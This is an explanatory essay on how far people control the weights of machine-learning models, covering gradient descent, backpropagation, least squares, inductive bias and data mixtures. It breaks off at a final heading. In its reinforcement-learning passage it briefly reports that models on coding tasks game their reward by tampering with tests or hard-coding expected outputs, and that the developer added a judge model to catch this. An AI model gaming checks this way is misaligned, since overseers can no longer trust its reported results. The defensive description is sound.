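# Human control over the internal workings of machine learning, and the autonomy it leaves to AI systems

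## How a learning program arrives at its weights

In machine learning, people write a procedure for learning from examples, and running it produces the program that does the work. Spam filters, programs that read medical scans and the language models behind chatbots are all made this way. Most of these programs are large mathematical formulas with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Each weight determines how strongly one quantity in the formula affects another. People choose the form of the formula, the examples and the learning procedure, which then computes the weights.

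Nobody picks a learning program's weights, the numbers it uses to turn inputs into outputs, but people may still determine them indirectly through everything they do pick. How much this leaves undetermined, and whether it gives anyone a reason to call the system autonomous, depends on how training works. An example with two weights can show most of that process.

### From a hand-written rule to a learned one

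Suppose a removal firm wants to estimate how many hours a job will take from the number of flights of stairs and the number of rooms to clear. An experienced manager could write down a rule:

hours = 1 × flights + 1 × rooms

For a job with one flight and two rooms, the rule gives 3 hours. Both 1s in the rule are weights, and the manager set them. The manager also chose the features, the properties of the input that the rule uses, and could have added others, such as whether the customer owns a piano.

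For a learning program, the firm keeps the formula but supplies records of past jobs instead of the two weights. For example, one record has inputs (1, 2), for one flight and two rooms, and a target of 3, because the job took three hours. The firm also chooses starting weights, say (0, 0), and a loss function, which measures the model's errors and which training tries to reduce. A common choice is half the squared difference between prediction and target. Finally, the firm chooses a step size, or learning rate, say 0.1, which controls how far the weights move at a time. One training step then runs as follows.

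1. The model makes a prediction: 0 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 0.
2. The loss is ½ × (0 − 3)² = 4.5.
3. For each weight, the procedure works out how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. With this loss the slope equals (prediction − target) × input, which gives −3 × 1 = −3 for flights and −3 × 2 = −6 for rooms. Both are negative, so raising either weight would lower the loss.
4. The procedure subtracts the step size times the slope from each weight. The new weights are 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 and 0 + 0.6 = 0.6.

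The next prediction is 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.5, and the loss has fallen to 1.125. A second step raises the prediction to 2.25. Further steps move the weights towards (0.6, 1.2), where the prediction is 3 and the weights stop changing. This method is called gradient descent, and the gradient is the full list of slopes. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) gives the same update for a network with any number of weights.

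People chose the inputs, the record with its target, the weighted sum, the starting point (0, 0), the loss function and the 0.1. The procedure computed the prediction of 0, the slopes, the weights 0.3 and 0.6, and the 1.5. Nobody typed in 0.3, but once the firm had made its choices, that weight could have had no other value.

Small changes in these choices matter a good deal. A step size of 0.2 would have hit the target in one step. With 0.5, the prediction would have jumped to 7.5, further from 3 than where it began, and later steps would have swung wider still. The starting point also affects the result. From (1, 0), the weights would have settled near (1.4, 0.8), which also predicts 3 hours, as do the manager's weights of (1, 1). These rules agree on the one job in the records but can differ on others. For three flights and one room, the manager's rule gives 4 hours, and the rule learned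 from (0, 0) gives 3. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data.

A real firm would use thousands of records, and the final weights would be a compromise among them. The firm would also hold back some records as a test set, to see how the model does on jobs it wasn't trained on. If the model does badly, Stein and Raidl note, researchers adjust their settings and train again. People judge the weights by their results and reject many sets, without editing any of the weights directly.

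### Hidden layers and backpropagation

In the removal example, training leaves the manager's two features unchanged and sets only how much each counts. A neural network also has extra units, called a hidden layer, between the inputs and the output. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple bent function, such as one that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without the bend, two layers of weighted sums would be equivalent to one.

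The example can be extended with a single hidden unit. Both weights leading into it start at 0.5, and the weight leading out of it starts at 1. For the same job, the hidden unit has the value 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. The prediction is also 1.5, which is 1.5 too low. The slope for the outgoing weight is the error times the hidden value, −1.5 × 1.5 = −2.25, so that weight moves to 1.225. To correct the incoming weights, the procedure first carries the error back through the outgoing weight, −1.5 × 1 = −1.5, and then multiplies the result by each input. This gives slopes of −1.5 and −3, so the weights move to 0.65 and 0.8. The next prediction is about 2.76.

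The hidden unit started out weighting stairs and rooms equally and now gives more weight to rooms. No one defined the quantity it measures. Training therefore sets both an intermediate feature and the weight that feature carries in the answer in the same step. A single unit like this adds nothing useful here, but a few hundred can come to respond to different combinations, such as many rooms at the top of many stairs.

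Backpropagation is the method for finding all these slopes in a network of any depth. It changes the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j by

Δw = −ε × δⱼ × yᵢ

where ε is the step size, yᵢ is the output of the sending unit, and δⱼ is the rate at which the loss rises with the total input to the receiving unit. At the output of the removal model, δ is just the prediction minus the target. For a hidden unit, the procedure takes the δ of every unit that it feeds, multiplies each by the connecting weight, adds up the products and multiplies the total by the slope of the hidden unit's own function. One pass forward to get the prediction and one pass backward to get the δs yield a slope for every weight, whether there are three or three hundred billion.

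Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described back-propagation in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* and credited David Parker and Yann Le Cun with finding variants independently. They thought its ability to create useful new features set it apart. The perceptron, an earlier learning machine, also had detectors between input and output, but people fixed their input connections by hand. By contrast, the desired states of a hidden unit are "not specified by the task".

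One of their networks had to tell whether a row of six on/off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. A single input carries no evidence either way, so no weighted sum of the six can do this. The network had two hidden units and learned the task after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. Weights at equal distances from the middle were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancels to zero. Their sizes were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which ensures that no other pattern cancels. The researchers had chosen the number of units, a step size of 0.1 and random starting weights between −0.3 and 0.3, but this arrangement of weights came from training.

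Their other example is closer to what people now call a learned representation, the pattern of internal values a trained network uses to encode its input. They took two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in total. The trees gave 104 facts such as "this person has that aunt", and a network trained on 100 of them got the other four right. The input gave each person a separate unit and held no information about nationality or age. But after training, one hidden unit mostly separated English people from Italian, another encoded the generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

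These networks cannot start with all their weights at zero, as the removal model did, because hidden units that begin with identical weights get identical updates and remain copies of each other. Programmers therefore start with small random weights. A number called the random seed determines these weights and the other chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. A person may choose the seed, but rarely with any idea how it will affect a given weight.

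Most of what people decide in advance falls under two more terms, architecture and hyperparameters. The architecture is the layout of a model, chosen before any weight is set, which determines which quantities the model computes from which others. Stein and Raidl describe it as defining a set of possible networks, alike in structure but with different weights, from which training selects one. A hyperparameter is any setting of the model or the training procedure that people or programs choose before training; the standard example is the step size. According to Stein and Raidl, modellers often guess such settings and then improve them by trial and error. Choosing them is hard partly because the update to any one weight can depend on the current values of all the others, so engineers can seldom predict how changing a setting will affect a particular weight.

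### Two meanings of "weighting the data"

The phrase "weighting the data" has two meanings, and confusing them can lead to errors in an argument about human control. It can refer to the weights that a model puts on its inputs, such as the 0.6 that the removal model gives to each flight of stairs. Training sets that number, and the model applies it to every job. The phrase can also refer to how much each training example counts in the loss. People, or a program they have written, set these example weights before or during training.

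Suppose the firm has records of two jobs, each with one flight and two rooms, and one took 3 hours while the other took 5. No weights fit both. If the records count equally, training from (0, 0) settles on a prediction of 4 hours, with weights (0.8, 1.6). If the firm decides that the slower job should count three times as much, perhaps because late finishes cost it money, the prediction becomes 4.5 hours and the weights (0.9, 1.8). The firm chose the 3 to 1 ratio knowing it would raise the prediction, but it did not choose the resulting weights.

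Showing an example twice has much the same effect as doubling its example weight, and repetition is the usual method for makers of language models, which are networks that predict how a text continues. In *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute for AI's account of its open models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) distinguish a data pool, the cleaned text available, from a data mix, the text used in training, which may repeat parts of the pool. Reflection, an AI company, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that Beam's training went over the company's collection of computer code 2.32 times on average, but over its non-English web text only 0.71 times, so some of that text was never used.

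### How a language model gets its weights, and what happens in use

Language models are trained in several stages. Pretraining comes first, starts from random weights, and takes most of the computing power. Each later stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. In pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, and the loss is large when it gave the actual next token a low probability. The text itself supplies the target, so no one has to label anything. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in *K2-Horizon* (2026), credit this stage with most of a model's knowledge and its general command of language.

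Large models are trained with the same kind of step that the removal firm took, but on a much larger scale. Beam has 501.3 billion weights, and its pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens. The length that Reflection reports for the opening phase implies roughly 470,000 updates over the whole run. After pretraining, many laboratories continue with the same objective on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text, a stage they call midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens for midtraining, compared with 5.9 trillion in their pretraining mix.

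Fine-tuning further trains an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are demonstrations of good answers, and the model again learns to predict the next token. People do not have to write the demonstrations. For Beam, an earlier version of the model generated them, and Reflection kept those that passed its filters for correctness and quality.

Reinforcement learning uses no target text. The model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the update makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more probable. Beam made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. People decide what earns a score, but the ways of earning it emerge from the model's attempts. On programming tasks, automatic tests give the score, and a model can pass by tampering with the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. Reflection therefore had another model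 check the passing solutions against a written rubric, and gave no credit for correctness to those it flagged. Reflection revised the rubrics during the run as new tricks kept appearing. Engineers can also exempt weights from a stage of training. During Beam's reinforcement learning, they froze the weights that determine which parts of the network process each token.

Using a model is a different operation from training it. When the removal firm enters three flights and one room and reads off 3 hours, the model runs only a forward pass, with no target, loss or update. Similarly, a question typed to an ordinary chatbot changes the values that flow through the network, and therefore the reply, but none of the weights. Two replies to the same question can still differ, because the software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A company may collect conversations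 and train on them later, but somebody has to start that new training run. Reinforcement learning mixes the two operations, since the model learns from answers it produces. In Beam's case, new weights arrived while long attempts were still in progress, so a single attempt could span several versions of the model.

### Who or what sets each item in a present-day model

Few of a large model's settings are determined entirely by people or entirely by machine. Beam's peak learning rate in pretraining was 7.63701912 × 10⁻⁴, which is too precise for anyone to have picked by feel. Reflection's engineers chose the form of an equation relating the best learning rate to model size, amount of data and batch size (the number of tokens behind each update). They took two of its exponents from earlier research, and a regression on many smaller training runs determined the rest.

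Choosing web pages for Beam took more steps. Staff wrote instructions for a language model that judged whether a page was worth keeping. Its judgments on several hundred thousand pages became training data for a small classifier, which sorted the English web text into twenty tiers of quality. Staff then decided how many tiers to keep. Keeping the top six worked best in the largest trial runs, but Reflection kept nine, reasoning that the real run would be far longer than any trial and would need broader coverage. The engineers also had to interpret the trial results. They disregarded any change in efficiency below 5 per cent, since a different random seed or chance in sampling could account for it.

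Practice differs between laboratories. The K2 Team copied the depth, width and attention layout of three of its models from Qwen3, an existing family of models. It trained separate versions of its largest model for different skills, then merged their weights into one set. The merge took a few minutes and used no training examples. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates side by side in supervised fine-tuning. The table follows Beam, but its entries on features and replies apply to language models in general.

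| Item | In the *Beam Model Technical Report* | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 52 layers; in most of them, 256 sub-networks, of which 8 handle any given token | People, with the help of trials on smaller models |
| Loss function in pretraining | Next-token error, plus small terms that keep the sub-networks in balanced use | People |
| Learning rate | Peak of about 7.64 × 10⁻⁴ | An equation fitted to smaller runs; people chose its form |
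| Starting weights | Mostly random draws; a few fixed values, such as −2.5 for one group | A random number generator, within limits that people set |
| Training text | 23.8 trillion tokens, 35% from the English web and 35% code | People decide the sources and the mix; rules and classifiers accept or reject single documents |
| Example weights | Better English web pages repeat up to about twice | People choose the schedule; a classifier ranks the pages |
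| Final weights | 501.3 billion numbers | Gradient-based updates |
| Learned features | Values in the hidden layers | The same updates; no one specifies them one by one |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | Automatic tests, with a judge model that looks for cheating | People approve tasks and rubrics; programs and the judge give each score |
| A reply to a user | Tokens drawn one after another | The fixed weights, the user's text and chance |

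## What people fix when they design a learning system

"Setting" a number in a program can mean typing it in, limiting the range it can fall in, or looking at finished programs and keeping the best. Someone can have one of these kinds of control over a mechanism without the others, so the claim that nobody set a model's weights doesn't answer most of the question about human control.

### Five kinds of control

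It helps to separate five things that a person may be able to do.

- Set a value: choose the number itself, as the removal manager did in writing 1 × flights + 1 × rooms.
- Restrict the possible values: rule some numbers out. Leaving the piano out of the formula amounts to fixing its weight at zero.
- Select among finished results: let a process produce several mechanisms and keep one.
- Foresee the result: know before the process runs what it will produce.
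- Inspect and correct: find the part of a finished mechanism that causes an error and repair it without spoiling the rest.

A person who can choose what goes into a process, and knows what each choice would produce, has nearly as much control over the result as someone who specifies it directly. Foresight alone does not give control, since an astronomer can predict an eclipse but can't change it.

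Selecting among trained models gives an engineer only weak control over their weights. Training 1,000 models and keeping the best amounts to about ten yes-or-no decisions, since ten such decisions can distinguish 1,024 (2¹⁰) options. A computer needs sixteen or more to record a single weight at the precision usual in large models.

### Least squares: weights that nobody picks

Least-squares regression is a good first test, because it is old, simple and fully understood. It looks for the weighted sum of the features that makes the total squared error on the records as small as possible. Write the records as a table X, with a row for each job and a column for each feature, and list the hours in y. The best weights are then

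w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

where Xᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped and the −1 marks an inverse, the matrix counterpart of dividing. The formula has no starting point, step size or random seed.

Suppose the removal firm has three records. Clearing one room on the ground floor took 1 hour, one room up one flight took 3 hours, and two rooms up one flight also took 3 hours. The formula gives a weight of 2 for flights and ⅔ for rooms. The resulting predictions are 40 minutes, 2 hours 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes, each off by 20 minutes.

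The firm restricted the answer to weighted sums of two features. Given that restriction and the decision to minimise squared error, the three records determined the weights, 2 and ⅔, without anyone picking those numbers.

The firm could also have worked out by hand, in advance, how different records would change the weights. If the third job had taken an hour longer, the weight for flights would have stayed at 2 and the weight for rooms would have risen to 1. If the second job had taken an hour longer, the weight for flights would have risen to 3 and the weight for rooms would have fallen to ⅓. Someone who wanted particular weights could work backwards and make up records that produce them. "Nobody set the weights" is therefore true of a method that statisticians regard as an ordinary tool, so it does not by itself show that people have lost control.

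In a larger case, with a million records and several thousand features, the formula still determines a single answer, but no one could say what it is without running the computation.

The answer is unique only when the columns of X are independent, meaning that no column is a combination of the others. Suppose the firm adds a third feature, the number of steps, and every flight in its records has 14 steps. The inverse then no longer exists. A rule that adds 2 hours per flight and nothing per step fits the records exactly as well as one that adds nothing per flight and ¹⁄₇ of an hour per step, and so does any weighted average of the two. These rules would give different predictions for a house with 20 steps per flight, but the firm can't use its records to choose between them. The same problem arises whenever there are more features than records. Neural networks have no such formula for their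 weights, and large ones can usually fit their training data in many different ways.

### Control and opacity

The opposite case would be a program that runs a country's income tax, with twenty million lines written by hundreds of programmers over forty years. People typed every threshold and rule, so they set its values as completely as anyone could. But nobody can follow the whole program, so the staff can't foresee what it will do with an unusual return, and a repair in one place may break something in another.

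People determined everything about this program, yet it is opaque: they cannot follow its workings. The removal firm's regression is transparent, even though nobody chose its weights. Opacity is therefore not evidence about who determined a mechanism, and calling a system a black box does not establish that its workings were outside people's control when they designed it. Opacity does take away people's ability to foresee what a system will do and to correct it.

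Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, thought that machine learning made software much harder to correct. Programmers can more easily find and isolate a bug in traditional software, he said, but in learned software "changing one thing changes everything else", and not even Google could fix one bug without changing the rest (Vanian, 2016, *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Still A Work In Progress*). The difference is one of degree, since a change to one part of an old hand-written program can also affect distant parts. The three-record regression is a small example of this in learned software, where an extra hour on the second job changed both weights.

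| | Manager's rule | Least squares, two features | Huge hand-written program | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the values | Yes | No | Yes | Almost never |
| Restrict them | Yes | Yes; with the data, to one point | Yes | Yes, but many points remain |
| Select among results | No need | Only by changing the data or features | By testing versions | Yes, from a limited number of runs |
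| Foresee the result | Yes | Yes, by arithmetic | In parts | Seldom for any one weight |
| Inspect and correct | Yes | Yes | With a risk of side effects | With difficulty |

### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorems

A learning program needs restrictions, because records alone never determine what to predict for a new case. In 1980, Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ...", a definition that Gordon and desJardins quote and then broaden. Some biases are absolute. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, pointed out that a program with a fixed language for describing concepts may be unable to describe the right one, however much data it has. A plain weighted sum is such a language, since it cannot express whether a row of inputs is symmetric.

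A bias can also be too loose. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) describes the designer's problem as finding a set of candidate rules large enough to contain a solution, but small enough that a rule that generalises can be found with a training set of reasonable size. Baxter wrote that experts typically supplied this bias by hand, through skill and insight.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in their best-known form in 1996, are the standard proof that some bias is unavoidable. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with an example. On each of three mornings, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the mornings before. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. The record of earlier mornings has seven possible states (one before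 the first guess, two before the second and four before the third). A learning algorithm assigns a guess to each state, so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms.

The rule "always guess tasty" is right every time in one sequence, makes one mistake in three sequences, makes two mistakes in another three, and is wrong every time in the last. The other 127 rules have the same tally, including those that predict the opposite of whatever came before. This is because at every step one outcome makes the guess right and the other makes it wrong, so each pattern of hits and misses belongs to exactly one sequence. Averaged over all eight sequences, every rule is wrong half the time.

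Sorting works the same way. Suppose a bowl of food can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which gives eight kinds, and someone has tasted six of them and sorted them into two groups. The last two kinds could fall into those groups in four ways. Whatever a learning program predicts, it gets both right in one of the four cases, one right in two, and neither right in one.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, which keeps whichever method does best on held-out data, would then have no better formal justification than keeping the method that does worst. The result also applies to human judgement that follows a fixed procedure. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), a scientist who uses the data to pick from a fixed set of favourite algorithms is formally another learning algorithm, so the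 theorems apply to the scientist too.

The equality in the theorems comes from counting every possible world the same. It does not prove that algorithms do equally well in practice, and Wolpert explicitly denied claiming so. Under that assumption, nobody can learn anything about the seventh bowl from tasting the first six. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert needed to justify the assumption and never did. They report that earlier critics called it the definition of a universe where learning is impossible. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) had already drawn the practical lesson that learning has a chance only if the learner excludes such cases.

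A weaker but still useful result holds without the assumption. For any algorithm that takes only data, there is some situation where it does badly and a different algorithm does well. So no such algorithm is universal, and each one has an inductive bias.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, by which they mean a set of candidate rules that the user supplies for the task at hand. In least squares, for example, somebody must choose the columns of X before the formula can be applied. It is fair to expect such an algorithm to do as well as possible relative to the model, and theory can guarantee that good methods do. On this view, a person's assumption enters every application openly. However, the theorems don't show where a bias comes from. A researcher may have thought hard about it, or it may have come with a default setting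 that no one on the project looked at.

### How much an architecture rules out

Design can remove almost all the freedom that a layer of a network would otherwise have. Take a layer that receives a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels and produces a map of the same size, with one number for each position. Image and map have 1,024 entries each. In a fully connected layer every entry in the map depends on every pixel through a weight of its own, which makes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. (Layers often also add constants, which engineers call biases. These have nothing to do with inductive bias, and the counts here leave them out.)

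A convolutional layer, the usual choice for images before transformers became common, restricts the weights in two ways. First, each entry in the map depends only on the 3 × 3 patch of pixels around its own position, with zeros used for any pixels beyond the border. This fixes all but 8,836 of the million weights at zero. Second, every position uses the same nine numbers, called the filter, so the remaining 8,836 connections share nine weights.

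Engineers impose both restrictions before training because of what they know about pictures. Neighbouring pixels tend to be related, and an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. If an object moves one pixel to the right, its pattern in the map does too, at least away from the borders. The fully connected layer could behave the same way, since the convolutional layer's possible settings are a tiny subset of its own, but it would have to learn this from examples.

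A drawback of the restriction is that one 3 × 3 layer cannot compare the left side of the image with the right side. Each further layer extends the reach by one pixel in every direction, so a network needs sixteen layers in total before a single unit can respond to both the left and right edges of an image 32 pixels wide.

Designers exercise a great deal of control when they reduce a layer from 1,048,576 weights to nine, but they leave open what the layer detects. If each of the filter's three rows is −1, 0, 1, it responds to vertical edges where the image gets brighter from left to right, and if all nine weights are ⅑, it blurs the image. Even if each weight could take only 256 values, there would be 256⁹ possible filters, or about 4.7 × 10²¹. Training sets the weights of each of the many filters in a real network.

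### Which of the fitting rules training reaches

When several rules fit the data, the loss function, the optimiser and the regularisation determine which one the system learns. The optimiser is the procedure that uses the slopes of the loss to change the weights. Regularisation is anything that discourages some solutions, most often a penalty that engineers add to the loss when weights are large.

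The removal firm's first record, one flight and two rooms in 3 hours, shows all of this with two weights. Any pair fits it perfectly if the flights weight plus twice the rooms weight equals 3. Plain gradient descent from (0, 0) reached (0.6, 1.2), because it moves each weight in proportion to its input. An optimiser that uses only the sign of each slope and moves every weight by 0.1 per step goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in ten steps, which happens to be the manager's rule. Adam, a widely used optimiser, takes steps close to these at the start of training.

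Adding a penalty leads to different weights. A tiny penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute sizes favours the smallest total that still gives 3 hours. A unit of weight on rooms counts double in this job, so flights get zero weight and the weights come out at almost exactly (0, 1.5). A penalty on the squares of the weights spreads the weight across both instead. If it is as strong as the squared error, the weights shrink to (0.5, 1) and the model no longer quite fits its only record.

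| Choice | Weights (flights, rooms) | Estimate for one flight, two rooms | Estimate for three flights, one room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (0.6, 1.2) | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Equal steps from (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Tiny penalty on absolute sizes | (0, 1.5) | 3 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Penalty on squares, equal in strength to the error | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours |

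How the loss counts errors matters just as much when records conflict. If the same job took 3, 3 and 9 hours, squared error gives an estimate of 5 hours, the average. Absolute error gives 3 hours, the middle value, because it gives the 9-hour record much less influence.

When a model has only two weights, a person can calculate beforehand what rule each penalty will produce and choose the penalty accordingly. In a large network, engineers know the general effect of a choice but not its effect on each weight. They know that a penalty on the squares of the weights will keep them small, but not which ones will end up near zero.

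### The case that people do most of the work

Some researchers think these design decisions matter so much that it is misleading to say that machines learn. Vanian reports that Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said at a 2016 conference, "Machine learning is still 99% human work." Etzioni gave the example of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which had just beaten a human champion. People had built its networks and chosen its training data.

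Etzioni gave a fuller version in *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), a Stanford HAI interview about that language model. He called "machine learning" a misnomer and argued that saying machines learn is like saying baby penguins fish, but the parents catch the fish, chew it up and feed it to them. In his view, people define the problem and the representation, and the machine does only the "last mile" of finding the statistical regularities in the data, at which it is superhuman.

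Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told Fortune that with deep learning "you essentially have software writing software". He and Etzioni were describing the same procedure and disagreed mostly about what to count. The 99 per cent may well have been right in 2016 as a measure of effort. But people choose almost none of the numbers inside the finished model. Beam's makers fixed only the starting values of a few groups of weights. For the result as a whole there may be no correct percentage, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its length and how much to its width.

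The researchers who trained the symmetry network in 1986 supplied the conditions in which training could reach the 1 : 2 : 4 arrangement of weights. They did not have that arrangement beforehand, unlike a parent penguin, which has the fish before the chick gets it. "Representation" can mean either the encoding of the input, which people choose, or the representation in the hidden layers, which the network learns through training. According to Nautilus, engineers first chose the features themselves, such as single pixels or sharp edges between light and dark, and those choices limited which patterns a system could find. They then grew tired of designing features and turned to deep networks so that the computer would find its own.

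Some of the human labour has also disappeared. When Etzioni repeated his figure in a 2018 talk, he explained, according to MIT Technology Review, that machine learning needs large amounts of data, all labelled, for example as "dog" or "cat". Pretraining a language model requires no such labels, and for Beam a language model even did the first round of judging web pages. In the 2020 interview, Etzioni said that a program that could frame its own learning problem, label the data and write the loss function would be a warning sign of more general AI. Programs now do some of these tasks, so his percentage describes a particular period.

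In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues against the "theory-free ideal", the belief that machine learning lets scientists draw conclusions from data without assumptions about the subject. Andrews argues that machine learning needs background assumptions because it is a form of induction, or reasoning from observed cases to new ones. Philosophers since Hume have held that induction needs such assumptions, and the no-free-lunch theorems in mathematics suggest the same. In machine learning, the assumptions enter when people formulate the problem, collect and prepare the data, design and train the model, and evaluate it.

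Andrews's main example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Its input includes an alignment of related sequences from many organisms, because biologists know that parts of a protein that touch tend to change together in evolution. The designers treated the task as finding which parts lie close together in space, and built the architecture to solve that problem. They also wrote loss terms based on particular facts about proteins. One puts heavy weight on orienting the components correctly, and another, used in fine-tuning, penalises shapes that violate the geometry of the chemical bonds between components.

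These design choices steered the weights without specifying them. The AlphaFold team assumed that the data contained a rule connecting a protein's sequence to its shape, and used training because nobody could write the rule down. Andrews's argument establishes that people must restrict what a model can learn, and AlphaFold shows how much it helps to do so with knowledge of the subject. Neither shows that people chose the rule that training found.

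In the paper's other example, people had a lot of influence over the result but little control. Biologists who study which genes are active in single cells often compress measurements of thousands of genes into a flat, coloured plot, and they recommend the method as free of human bias. Andrews draws on tests by Tara Chari and Lior Pachter, who applied such a method to a shape they already knew. The plot obscured the shape and showed groups that weren't there. The researchers' choices had strongly affected the result in ways nobody foresaw, and people who believed the result came from the data alone could mistake the effects of those choices for discoveries. "Theory", in Andrews's broad sense, includes assumptions that people make without noticing. Such assumptions count against the theory-free ideal, but they are weak evidence that people control the outcome.

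A third version of the case rests on judgement. In *Phronesis and Automated Science*, Ratti argues that no set of rules can settle the decisions biologists make when they use machine learning. These decisions include whether a program trained to find genes in human DNA will work well enough on mouse DNA, which features to include, how to label a database for users whose needs the curator has to guess, and what the groups a program has found mean biologically. Ratti borrows Aristotle's terms *techne*, the skill of making something by known rules, and *phronesis*, the practical wisdom to see what a particular situation requires. He thinks machine learning needs both, and that only techne can be automatic.

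A biologist can choose well between finished programs by comparing their sensitivity and precision, without knowing any of their weights. Suppose a stretch of DNA contains 100 enhancers, which are segments that increase the activity of genes. One program flags 50 places and is right about 45, so its precision is 90 per cent and its sensitivity, the share of enhancers it finds, is 45 per cent. Another flags 160 places and is right about 80, so its precision is 50 per cent and its sensitivity is 80 per cent. Which program is better depends on whether a false lead is worse for the laboratory than a missed enhancer.

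Ratti's claim that such judgement can never become automatic is harder to accept. His main reason is that experts rely on intuitions they cannot explain even to themselves, so nobody can turn those intuitions into rules. But learning from examples is useful precisely when nobody can state the rule. Reflection's classifier, for instance, learned to rank web pages by quality from examples of earlier judgements. Ratti also argues that human intuition depends on a biological constitution that computers lack. This may show that a program would not judge as a person does, but a laboratory mainly needs to know whether the program's judgements are good enough, and somebody has to set that standard.

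## How much each training example counts

People choose most of what goes into a network's training data, and they can also decide how much each part of it counts. They can leave a document out, repeat it, enlarge the share of text that comes from its source, or multiply its loss by an example weight. All of these change the same sum. If ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example, ℓ₂ the loss on the second and so on, training tries to reduce

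c₁ℓ₁ + c₂ℓ₂ + … + cₙℓₙ

where each c is how much its example counts, which is a different kind of number from the weights inside the model. Selection and filtering set c to zero for whatever they reject. Repetition turns a 1 into a 2 or a 3. A mixture proportion fixes the total for a whole source, such as Wikipedia, and an example weight can take any value.

### Filters and mixtures

No one decides individually how much each document counts in training a large language model. For Beam, Reflection's staff chose the sources and their proportions, and used rules and a classifier to judge each page. Because training repeated some sources more than others, a token of code counted about three times as much as a token of non-English web text. Ettinger and colleagues chose separate data mixes for Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining.

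A document filtered out of training can't affect the model, but the same knowledge may be available elsewhere in the data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained pairs of small language models, one on a full body of text and one on the same text with a particular kind of sentence removed. In one test they removed sentences with words such as "any" or "anymore" that normally need a negation nearby. On 100 pairs of sentences, the model trained on the full 5.6 billion tokens favoured the grammatical sentence 86 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the model trained on the filtered text. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

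Facts were harder to keep out of the model by filtering its training data. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that named both places, as well as sentences that named only one if that name was fairly rare. On 3,221 facts that Wikipedia mentions often enough for a model to learn, accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The filter probably missed some wordings, and a model can sometimes infer an answer from related facts or guess it correctly because it is a common answer.

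Mixture proportions are harder still to reason about, because giving one source a larger share leaves less for the others. The Pile's developers chose the proportions for their public collection of text from 22 sources by rules of thumb. Other developers trained models on different mixtures and compared them on tasks they cared about, which can take thousands of training runs and may fit the mixture too closely to those tasks.

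Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, had a program choose the proportions instead, in three steps.

1. They trained a small reference model, with 280 million weights, on the default mixture.
2. They trained a second model of the same size, called the proxy, while a program adjusted how much each source counted. For each source the program computed the excess loss, the proxy's loss minus the reference model's. A large excess means that the text is learnable, since the reference model learned it, but that the proxy still does badly on it.
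3. They averaged the proportions over the whole proxy run and used them to train a model with 8 billion weights.

In the second step, the program multiplies each source's share by e raised to its excess loss, then scales the shares so that they add up to one. If two sources start at 50 per cent each, with excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, their new shares are about 55 and 45 per cent. (A small correction keeps any share from reaching zero.) The proxy's weights and the shares change in turn, so the procedure searches for

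min over the weights, max over the shares, of Σ shareᵢ × excess lossᵢ

which amounts to making the worst source as good as possible.

The two small models needed 8 per cent as much computing as the large one. With the new mixture, the large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and it reached the accuracy of the default mixture after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Its loss fell on all 22 sources, including those whose share had shrunk. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text, and that it can learn little from very unpredictable text beyond what it already does when it starts, so the mixture can include less of both and more of the sources in between.

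The program raised the share of Pile-CC, a broad collection of web pages, from 11.2 to 60.6 per cent and cut the share of scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5 to 0.4 per cent. It calculated these figures after people had chosen the division into 22 sources, the aim of improving the worst one and the size of the proxy. The figures were too sensitive to the proxy's size. With a proxy of a billion weights, most of the increase went to a different web collection. Wikipedia's share fell by about a quarter, yet the model got better at questions based on Wikipedia.

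### How an example weight can wear off

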